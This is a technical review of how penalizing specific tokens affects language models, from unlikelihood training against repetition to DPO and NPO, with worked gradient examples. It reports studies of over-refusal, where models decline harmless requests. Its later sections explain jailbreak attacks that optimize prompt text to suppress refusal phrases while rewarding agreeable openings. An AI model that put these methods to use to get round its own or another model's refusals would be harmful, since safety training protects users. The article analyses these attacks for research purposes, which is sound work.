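# Penalizing specific tokens in language models: effects on refusal in attacks and in training

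## What it means to penalize particular tokens

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most training raises the probability of tokens that people want, but a smaller family of methods lowers the probability of unwanted ones. These methods use a negative-token objective, a type of loss (the number an optimizer tries to make small) that falls when the model gives particular tokens or whole answers less probability. Researchers first used these objectives to stop models from repeating themselves. Attackers now use them to stop safety-trained models from refusing, and developers use them to make harmful answers less likely and to teach a model which of two answers people prefer.

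Refusals tend to contain stock phrases, so a penalty on those phrases is easy to specify. It is much harder to tell whether the penalty changes what the model is disposed to do or only how it words its answers.

### From scores to text

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives a small example. After the words "So long and thanks for", a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. In a vocabulary cut down to four words, the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all four, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

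The probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one token's probability always raises another's. If the logit of "all" drops from 1.2 to −1 and the other three logits stay the same, the probability of "all" falls to 0.08 and that of "the" rises to 0.54. The basic difficulty is that a penalty specifies which token should become less likely, but not what should replace it. Real training is more complicated than this example because all the logits depend on the same weights, so an update changes many of them at once.

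Ordinary likelihood training has no such gap. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. If the next word was "all", the loss is 0.82. If the model had given that word a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11. Developers apply this loss first to large amounts of text (pretraining) and then to requests paired with good responses (instruction tuning). A last stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of answers in which people have marked one as accepted and the other as rejected.

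### Where refusals come from, and what counts as one

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the preference stage with a question about how to embezzle money. The accepted answer points out that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one starts with fake expense reports. Models can also learn to refuse earlier, during instruction tuning, from data that pairs harmful requests with refusals as the target text. The loss is the same −log p, summed over the tokens of the refusal, with no separate term for the decision to refuse. Citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that around 5% refusal pairs in the data is usually enough for safe responses to around 95% of toxic prompts. *RISA* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that too much of this data makes the model refuse harmless requests as well, a failure known as over-refusal.

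This training typically produces what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls a hard refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The paper comes from OpenAI, which moved away from this style with GPT-5. The newer training includes a reinforcement learning stage that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Unsafe answers get no reward and unhelpful ones get little, so the model does best by giving a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, or by refusing with an explanation and an alternative.

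That makes "refusal" a less clear category than it used to be, and researchers define it differently. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as an explicit refusal if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what was asked. A warning doesn't count, but a refusal sentence followed by the requested content does. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the response delivered what the user wanted, regardless of what the assistant said it would do. They put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and in 77% of cases the model answered without complying. About 90% of those answers declined explicitly, and in the rest a reader had to infer the refusal.

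Some refusals come from systems that screen the model's input or output. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals the model writes from blocks by an input classifier or an output filter. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test for over-refusal, the classifier in front of Anthropic's Opus 5 stopped 17.4% of prompts. The model itself refused another 6.2%, and a penalty on its tokens could affect only those refusals.

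### The origin: a penalty against repetition

The best-known negative-token objective came from research on why language models repeat themselves, not from safety research. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. On average, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of words) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

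The model was biased toward repetition even when predicting only the next word of human text, which suggests that loops don't come only from small errors that pile up as it reads its own output. Its top prediction repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word did so 49% of the time. Penalizing all repetition would have been a bad idea, because about half of the words in human text are repeats of this kind.

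Welleck and colleagues' remedy was the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. The loss is close to zero when p is small and grows steeply as p approaches one. Its gradient can also have unintended effects on the probabilities of other tokens. They added it to the ordinary likelihood loss and tried two ways of choosing which tokens to penalize.

At the token level, the model trains on human text, and at each position the penalty covers every token that appeared earlier except the correct next token, so legitimate repeats aren't penalized. This version takes little compute, but it doesn't train the model on its own repetitive output. At the sequence level, the model continues a 50-token prompt for 100 tokens, and the penalty covers only the generated tokens that belong to a repeated n-gram. Fine-tuning this way took only 1,500 updates, about half of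 them ordinary token-level updates.

| Training | Repeated four-word runs, greedy decoding | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| With token-level penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| With sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| With both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, barely changed. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons. When the original used nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more likely tokens, they preferred the penalized model in only 59% of comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant. A small group of experts favored the penalized model more clearly.

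In an ablation in the same work, instead of penalizing repeated n-grams, Welleck and colleagues penalized a random 10% of the tokens the model had just written. On validation data, repetition under greedy decoding still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when the penalty targeted repeated n-grams. More than half of the improvement therefore occurred without choosing tokens for being repeated. Many of the random tokens were probably repeats anyway, since the output contained so many. Still, a penalty on a list of tokens can work for reasons that have little to do with which tokens are on the list, so a study that penalizes refusal phrases needs the same kind of control.

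Later work mostly confirmed the ranking of the two versions. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) rated the sequence-level penalty as more effective and criticized the token-level one for accidentally raising the probability of irrelevant tokens. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021), Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin added a reinforcement learning reward for text without repeats, which reduced repetition further.

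Researchers soon applied token penalties to content as well as surface features. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) penalized every token of replies that contradicted something said earlier, while training on consistent replies with the ordinary loss. The average perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, meaning the model gave them much lower probability, while that of ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. In one example, after a speaker had said they did not like running, the trained model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 226.9 and "I despise running" 9.4. When the speaker did like running, the values were 3.1 and 247.1. The penalty and the ordinary training had together taught the model when "love" and "despise" fit, rather than making either word unlikely in general. These few chosen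 examples don't show how much the penalty did by itself, but they are evidence that penalizing tokens can change more than vocabulary.

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) applied the same loss to factually wrong words and added a second term to keep the model's other predictions close to their original values. Welleck and colleagues mention a related method, "negative training", that was aimed at bad behavior from the start. He and Glass used it in 2019 against generic and malicious replies in dialogue.

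### Three later uses

Token penalties appear in three settings in current work on refusal. An attacker cannot always change a model's weights, but can search for text to add to a prompt that makes refusal phrases improbable. A developer can change the weights to lower the probability of harmful answers directly. Preference training penalizes the answer that raters rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, relative to a reference model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the rejected answer.

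| Use | What the loss pushes down | What the optimizer changes | What the loss raises at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on refusal | Refusal phrases, such as an apology | The input; the weights stay fixed | Often a compliant opening, sometimes nothing |
| Safety fine-tuning | Harmful answers | The weights | Usually a refusal or another safe answer |
| Preference training | The rejected answer | The weights | The preferred answer in DPO, nothing in NPO |

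The last column is the main reason results are hard to interpret. If a loss makes one answer more likely and another less likely, either part of the loss could be responsible for the model's later behavior, and only an ablation that removes one part can separate their effects.

### Wording and disposition: four tests

A model's disposition is what it tends to do across rewordings, contexts and forced openings, rather than the words it uses in one response. Four questions help distinguish the two.

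A model penalized for using refusal phrases may still refuse in other words. Many evaluations would miss this because they rely on refusal matching, which scores an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list. In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%, although the models were still refusing. A list built around "I'm sorry" would have wrongly shown that refusals had collapsed. Stricter rules also miss some cases. The labeling instructions in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) require an explicit decline, which excludes a lecture or a safer alternative offered without a "no". The useful check for a penalty on refusal phrases is whether the answer contains what the user asked for.

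*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) comes close to testing this directly. Kim and Kim split refusals into the stock statement and the rationale that follows, then fine-tuned base models on one, the other or both. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets when trained on both parts, and with 2% and 6% when trained on rationales alone. So a model can learn to decline without the stock phrase, with a small increase in harmful compliance. Training on rationales alone also affected more than wording, since compliance with the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest-Safe rose from 39% to 71%. Kim and Kim left the phrases out of the training data rather than penalizing them, which is a gentler intervention than the ones in the table.

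A tester can check whether a model returns to refusing after a forced opening by writing the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is how", and having the model continue. The probability that the model then turns back to a refusal is its recovery probability, which will be close to zero if refusing depends entirely on the first few tokens. Developers can train for recovery. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the loss for one such method, which uses ordinary likelihood training on target answers that begin with a short agreeable opening and then refuse.

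The change may or may not carry over to new requests. For fine-tuning, these are requests that were not in the training data. For an attack, they are requests that the added text was not optimized for (and since the weights have not changed, removing the text should restore the old behavior). It also matters which feature of a new request triggers the change. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal statement only to training answers whose request contained one particular word, such as "shoot". Compliance with new, harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with "steal" questions stayed at 64%. The pattern held for the other words, though less cleanly for "money", where compliance dropped whichever word they had chosen. The change in behavior depended more on a word in the question than on the question's meaning.

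After a penalty removes a model's refusals, researchers can test whether the model still represents requests as harmful by comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. If the two remain distinguishable, the penalty has probably stopped the model from refusing requests it still recognizes as harmful. Outward behavior is a poor guide to whether that recognition remains. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse and found that the method, as well as the data, shaped how the model computed its refusal. Recognition alone is a weak safeguard, because a model that represents a request as harmful and still answers it, in any wording and on requests it has never seen, has a changed disposition.

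## How the main losses work, with worked numbers

A loss changes a model through its gradient. For each logit, the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit increases. The optimizer lowers logits with positive gradients and raises those with negative ones. These gradients leave out the weights that produce the logits, but they show which tokens gain from a penalty on another token, and they can be worked out by hand.

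### Two ways to penalize one token

The penalized token has probability p, and any other token j has probability p_j. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). Its gradient is p on the penalized token's logit and −p_j · p/(1 − p) on the logit of each other token j. The gradient ascent loss is log p, the ordinary likelihood loss with its sign reversed. Its gradient is 1 − p on the penalized token's logit and −p_j on the logit of each other token j.

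The two losses push in exactly the same direction. Multiplying the gradient ascent gradients by p/(1 − p), the odds of the penalized token, gives the unlikelihood gradients. Only the strength of the push differs, and it differs a lot:

| Probability of the penalized token | Unlikelihood gradient on its logit | Gradient ascent gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
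| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on a token when its probability p is high, and the push fades as the token becomes rare. Gradient ascent barely moves a token at 0.99 but pushes at nearly full strength on one with a probability near zero. The unlikelihood loss reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss, log p, falls without limit as p approaches zero, so an optimizer can keep lowering it long after the token has become too unlikely to matter.

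Both losses raise the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gets the largest increase, regardless of its meaning.

### A penalty on "Sorry"

Suppose a safety-trained model is about to start its answer to a harmful request. It gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70, "Unfortunately" 0.15 and "Sure" 0.10. The rest of the vocabulary, treated as one token for simplicity, gets the remaining 0.05.

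One unlikelihood step of size 1 on "Sorry" lowers its logit by 0.70. Every other logit rises by its token's probability times the odds of "Sorry", which are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The increases are 0.35 for "Unfortunately", 0.23 for "Sure" and 0.12 for the rest. Each new probability is the old one times *e* to the power of the change in its logit, divided by the sum of these products. The second row of the table gives the result, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to different losses.

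| One step of size 1 | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Rest | Both refusal openers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Unlikelihood on "Sorry" | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gradient ascent on "Sorry" | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Likelihood on "Sure" | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Unlikelihood on "Sorry" plus likelihood on "Sure" | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
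| Unlikelihood on both refusal openers, separate terms | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Unlikelihood on both refusal openers, pooled | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

The probability of "Sorry" falls by 0.23, and more than half of that goes to "Unfortunately", which also begins refusals. A test that looked only for "Sorry" would record a drop of a third, although the chance of starting with either word falls by only about a ninth.

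In this example, ordinary likelihood training on "Sure" works better against refusal than the penalty. The gradient of −log p with respect to the logit of any non-target token j is p_j, so training on "Sure" lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 0.70, exactly as much as the penalty does. It also lowers the logit of the other refusal token, "Unfortunately", whereas the penalty raises it.

Combining the two losses, as Welleck and colleagues did, makes "Sure" the most likely opening. Their gradient analysis shows that the likelihood term lowers the logits of tokens that are neither penalized nor the target, while the unlikelihood term raises them. With equal weights, the unlikelihood term has the larger effect whenever the penalized token's probability is above 0.5. The penalized token, "Sorry", starts at 0.70, so the probability of "Unfortunately" still rises to 0.25, even though the target is "Sure".

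Adding "Unfortunately" to the penalty list may not stop it from gaining probability, depending on how the loss combines the penalties for "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Welleck and colleagues' loss has a separate −log(1 − p) term for each token on the list. The term for "Sorry" raises the logit of "Unfortunately" by 0.35, while the term for "Unfortunately" lowers it by only 0.15. The probability of "Unfortunately" therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.24.

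A pooled loss mostly avoids this. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) used −log(1 − m), where m is the total probability of all the penalized tokens. Both refusal logits now fall, by 0.70 and 0.15, and "Sure" gains the most. The probability of "Unfortunately" still rises slightly, to 0.18, because the drop in "Sorry" leaves more probability for the other tokens. For a list of refusal phrases, the choice between these two losses matters most when one phrase is much more likely than the others.

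All of this describes a single large step on invented numbers, and a long training run need not end where its first step points.

### Whole answers: DPO and NPO

Preference training penalizes entire answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so gradient ascent on this sum applies the gradients 1 − p and −p_j at every position.

DPO contains this kind of penalty. Let r₊ be the probability of the preferred answer under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let r₋ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss is −log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋), where β is a positive constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) split the gradient into likelihood training on the preferred answer and gradient ascent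 on the rejected answer, both multiplied by β(1 − a), where a is the value of the sigmoid. The rejected-answer term therefore has a gradient of β(1 − a)(1 − p) on the logit of each rejected token and −β(1 − a)p_j on the other logits. When training starts, both ratios are 1, so a is 0.5 and the multiplier is β/2. The multiplier shrinks as the model separates the two answers.

NPO drops the preferred answer. Its loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio for the unwanted answer, and its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient times a weight:

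W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

| Ratio r to the reference model | W with β = 1 | W with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It shrinks more slowly when β is smaller, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. The weight also depends on the answer's length, because r covers the whole answer. If training makes each of 100 tokens just 10% less likely, r falls to about 0.00003. The weight is then practically zero with β = 1, but 0.52 with β = 0.1.

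DPO's multiplier follows the same curve, with r₋/r₊ in place of r. If both answers become ten times less likely, r₋/r₊ is still 1 and the multiplier is at its starting value. The multiplier shrinks only when the gap between the answers widens, so a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood (likelihood displacement) doesn't by itself weaken the penalty.

### Collapse under gradient ascent

NPO came out of research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on part of its data. Gradient ascent was the standard method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested it on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, then tried to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They compared the result with a model trained only on the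 remaining authors.

With gradient ascent alone, the model's general ability quickly fell to zero. On the authors it was supposed to forget, it briefly came closer to the yardstick, then moved away again, and its output turned into gibberish. On the 1% task, the best point came at the sixth gradient step. Stopping early can prevent this collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable pattern in when to stop.

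They trace this "catastrophic collapse" to the gradient not fading, so an example that the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights about as much as before. For a simple logistic classifier, they proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof requires training inputs that barely overlap, which real text does not guarantee, so the experiments on a language model are stronger evidence.

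NPO did clearly better in those experiments. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from the yardstick's (a p-value above 0.05). On the 5% task, only variants of NPO passed. On the 10% task, NPO plus ordinary likelihood training on the remaining authors was the only method that both passed and kept most of the model's general ability. With more weight on the likelihood term, this combination worked even for removing 50% and 90% of the data.

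The added likelihood term protected general ability, as expected, but up to a point it also, surprisingly, improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed particular facts. When asked about a forgotten author, the model replied with a fluent sentence in the usual form but with the wrong details. The DPO variants and a method trained on "I don't know" gave that answer to commonsense questions as well, which resembles over-refusal.

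### The squeezing effect

A penalty that never fades is especially strange for an output that was already unlikely. Suppose a model has three likely outputs, with probabilities 0.60, 0.29 and 0.10, and training penalizes a fourth, with probability 0.01. Gradient ascent pushes the fourth output down with a gradient of 0.99, although there is almost no probability to remove.

| | Most likely | Second | Third | Penalized |
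|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.600 | 0.290 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| One gradient ascent step | 0.685 | 0.243 | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| One unlikelihood step | 0.601 | 0.290 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The second and third outputs lost probability, even though they weren't penalized and their logits rose. The logits of the three likely outputs rose by 0.60, 0.29 and 0.10. Normalizing the probabilities to sum to one is equivalent to subtracting 0.47 from every logit. Only the most likely output's logit rose by more than that, so only that output gained probability. About nine-tenths of its gain came from the second and third outputs, and the rest came from the penalized output.

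Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. They proved two guarantees for a single gradient ascent step:

- The penalized output loses probability.
- The most likely of the other outputs gains probability.

They also describe three trends, which hold in general but not in every case. Likely outputs tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, and when the penalized output is less likely. If all outputs start out equally likely, there is no squeeze, and the probability taken from the penalized output spreads evenly over the rest.

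The proof covers a classifier in which only the last layer learns. In that setting, a training step changes the logits exactly as in the two worked examples. The examples have different results because the penalized token starts at a different probability in each. Penalizing "Sorry", which started at 0.70, raised the probability of every alternative, while penalizing the output that started at 0.01 left almost no probability to redistribute and lowered all but one of the alternatives.

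An unlikelihood step is a rescaled gradient ascent step, so both guarantees apply to it too. It squeezes in the same direction, but 99 times more weakly at a probability of 0.01, so the last row of the table hardly changes. NPO offers less protection at the start because its weight depends on how far an output's probability has fallen since training began, not on how low it was initially. Its first step here is therefore identical to a gradient ascent step. After that step, the weight is 0.38 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 0.1.

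Standard DPO often resembles the second example. Its answer pairs usually come from people or other models, so both answers may be unlikely under the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland tested this case on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from a preference dataset and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the log-probabilities of many responses, including the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

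Almost all of these responses became less likely during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than the preferred answer's log-probability had risen under ordinary fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The measurement fits the theory well, but the top choices do not form a text that the model would have written by itself, because each one is predicted from the preferred answer up to that point.

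Two further results support the explanation. More fine-tuning before DPO makes a model's predictions more concentrated, and it also made the later decline steeper. To counter the decline, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, which made the rejected answers less rare. Both the decline of other responses and the gain of the top choices then slowed. The resulting answers were also better. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the modified model in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four epochs. With Claude 3 as judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%.

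Where the preferred and rejected answers share the same preceding text, the two halves of DPO act on the same set of logits. Their effects on all other tokens cancel, so only the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens move. This always holds at the first token of an answer, where refusals often begin, so a DPO pair that contrasts "Sorry" with "Sure" doesn't cause squeezing there. Squeezing can begin once the answers diverge. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the same work, Ren (2025) attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent" and not to negative gradients in general.

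When a model is given a harmful request, lowering the probability of an unlikely harmful answer should make its most likely response even more likely, whether that response is a refusal or a different harmful answer.

### Do unlikelihood gradients explode?

Researchers have revived unlikelihood for mathematical reasoning, but warn that its gradients can explode. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, point to the factor p/(1 − p) in the gradient on the other tokens, which is 99 when p is 0.99 and goes to infinity as p approaches one. They conclude that confident errors can overwrite what the model has learned. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, also warn of exploding losses and gradients.

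Pei and colleagues are right that the loss, −log(1 − p), has no upper limit, but their claim about the gradient is wrong, at least at the logits. The gradient on another token's logit has size p_j × p/(1 − p), where p_j is that token's probability. Since the other tokens share only 1 − p, p_j can be at most 1 − p, and the gradient on any single logit can be at most p. When p is 0.99, a token that held all of the remaining 0.01 would get a gradient of size 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. In their appendix, Pei and colleagues derive a gradient for the penalized token that is proportional to p and never exceeds one. Zhang proved more generally that, for the pooled loss, the absolute gradients on all logits add up to exactly 2m. Ordinary likelihood training has the same ceiling of 2, which it approaches when the correct token is very unlikely.

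The unlikelihood loss can still become infinite in low-precision arithmetic, which may round a probability of 0.9999 up to 1, even though the exact gradient is harmless. A more general problem is that unlikelihood training pushes strongly on most tokens in a model's own text, because the model predicts them with high confidence. For a token with probability 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01 in likelihood training but 0.99 in unlikelihood training. This difference adds up over an answer with thousands of tokens, and Mu and colleagues selected exactly the wrong answers to which the model assigned the highest probability.

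To address this, they multiplied the unlikelihood loss by 0.0001. Their method applies the ordinary loss to correct solutions that the model gives low probability, and the unlikelihood loss to incorrect solutions that it gives high probability. They tried three weights for the unlikelihood loss on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how often a single attempt solved problems from two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

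| Weight on the penalty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 30.2% | 24.8% |
| 0.0003 | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| 0.0001 | 35.4% | 26.7% |

The smallest weight did best and the middle one did worst, so there was no consistent trend. It isn't clear that the penalty helped much at any weight. Across six benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 26.2% without the penalty and 25.6% with it, compared with 20.2% for conventional fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 38.8%, 37.0% and 35.7%. After further reinforcement learning, the penalty added 0.6 points on the smaller model and nothing on the larger one. Nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of correct solutions.

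Zhang's experiment is a useful counterexample because it gave the penalty a full weight of one. The task was to translate English sentences into formal graphs of their meaning, and a program flagged every candidate token that would make the graph invalid. When training began, the flagged tokens had a combined probability of about 14%, so the gradients were already modest.

The penalty helped early and then faded, as the formula predicts. After a tenth of the training, it had raised accuracy by 3.6 to 11.0 points, depending on the amount of data. But on the smallest dataset, likelihood training alone brought the flagged probability below 2% within the first sixth of training, which left little for the penalty to reduce. The final difference in accuracy on that dataset averaged 0.7 points over five runs, ranging from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 5.0. The same overlap occurs in the "Sorry" example,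 where training on "Sure" had already lowered "Sorry" as much as a direct penalty would.

### Ordinary words inside bad answers

Even with moderate gradients, a penalty on a whole answer also penalizes many tokens that have nothing wrong with them. A flawed proof contains commas, articles and correct algebra as well as the mistake. The refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" consists almost entirely of words that are necessary in other answers.

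Pei and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. They prompt a model to act as, for instance, a careless student, and use that version as a negative teacher. The model in training solves a problem normally. For each token it writes, the method compares the probability under the negative teacher with the probability under an unprompted copy of the original model. The penalty is proportional to the difference if the token is more likely under the negative teacher, and zero otherwise. A comma that is highly likely under both gets almost no penalty.

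This gate is an improvement, but it doesn't fully separate mistakes from style. Pei and colleagues compared the average weight on tokens that carry the mathematics with the average weight on tokens that carry style. The gate still put 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight on style tokens, depending on how they produced the negative teacher. The ratio was 5.4 for an established method that imitates a teacher with access to the correct solution. Ren's thesis addresses a related problem in reinforcement learning by identifying tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalize.

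Their second remedy limits the loss itself by passing the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which turns it into 1/(2 − p). The gradient on the penalized logit becomes p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², times the gate. It peaks at one-eighth when p is two-thirds and falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.99, where the original loss would give 0.99. The small gradient at high probabilities protects punctuation. Applied to refusals, it would also protect any opening the model was nearly certain of, possibly including "I'm sorry".

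A third component discourages the model from making its sampled tokens much less likely than they were originally. When Pei and colleagues removed it, the model drifted sharply away from the original and training collapsed at around step 120. That version still had the gate and the limited gradient, so those two were not enough to keep training stable. The collapse suggests that exploding gradients are not the main danger. Many small updates in the same direction can also move a model far from the original if nothing limits the drift.

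The complete method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, words such as "Wait", which signal that the model is checking its work, rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per response. A penalty can therefore make careful reasoning more common without giving the model examples of it to copy.

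It is less certain that the model learned to avoid carelessness in particular. Pei and colleagues also tried a negative teacher with no careless persona, only an irrelevant Wikipedia passage added to the problem. It performed about as well as the default. Welleck and colleagues similarly gained much from penalizing random tokens.

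## Attacks that penalize refusal phrases while the weights stay fixed

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. One kind searches for text that makes refusal phrases unlikely.

### Adding a penalty to an agreeable opening

GCG, an earlier attack, rewards only an agreeable opening. Its loss is −log p for a few words of consent, on the expectation that a model that starts to agree will continue. *Don't Say No* (Zhou et al., 2024) keeps this term but weights the earlier tokens of the opening more heavily. It also adds an unlikelihood penalty on refusal phrases, multiplied by an adjustable weight.

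Rewarding "Sure" already makes "Sorry" less likely, so the penalty may not add much. The penalty is more useful when an answer opens agreeably but turns into a refusal a sentence later, because rewarding the opening words does little to prevent that.

Zhou and colleagues chose unlikelihood over a reversed likelihood loss for the sake of stability. The reversed loss, log p, has no lower limit, so it can swamp the reward for agreeing. Suppose an attacker compares two inputs (the probabilities are invented, the penalty has a weight of one, and a lower total is better):

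| | Probability of refusal phrase | Probability of agreeable opening | Total with unlikelihood | Total with reversed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −3.91 |
| Second input | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 3.00 | −6.21 |

With unlikelihood, the first input scores better, and the model agrees half the time. With reversed likelihood, the second input scores better because the refusal phrase has gone from very rare to extremely rare, even though the agreeable opening has become ten times less likely. The model can't collapse as it did in unlearning, because the weights are fixed, but the attack can settle on a useless input.

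### What fixed weights imply

A model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities whenever it gets the same input. If added text makes it comply, it would have complied with that text before anyone found it. The attack therefore reveals how the model already behaves in some context and cannot change the model's dispositions. Compliance after text that no user would ever type is still part of those dispositions, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary requests.

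Some of this hidden compliance appears without any attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, on 50 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, no answer counted as harmful compliance. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, and a judge (another language model that grades answers) accepted at least one answer as a success for half of the requests.

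Repeated sampling can produce a jump like this even if the model rarely complies. If a model complies 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. But the true figure may be lower than half, because the judge could make a mistake on any of the 100 answers, and some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. One refusal is still weak evidence that a model would never comply. An attack can succeed by making an answer that was already possible much more likely.

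### The ablation of the penalty's weight

Zhou and colleagues tested the refusal penalty by varying its weight, including setting it to zero. They plotted the results as curves without giving exact values. The models are several generations old, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, though its design is still instructive.

Setting the refusal penalty's weight to zero removes the penalty but keeps the heavier weighting of early tokens, so this control differs from GCG. Any gain as the weight rises from zero is due to the refusal penalty. The full attack's advantage over GCG combines the effects of both changes, so attributing all of it to refusal suppression would overstate the penalty's effect.

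Varying the penalty's weight also cannot show whether the penalty would help as much without the early-token weighting. The two could easily interact, because a model that agrees more firmly in its first few words is less likely to refuse later. The experiment also doesn't test a penalty on unrelated phrases, which would be the counterpart of Welleck and colleagues' random-token control.

### Why refusal matching fails here

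When researchers use refusal matching to score an attack, the absence of a listed phrase counts as success, which allows two kinds of error:

| | The answer gives real help | The answer gives no real help |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | Success, correctly | Success, wrongly |
| Refusal phrase present | Failure, wrongly | Failure, correctly |

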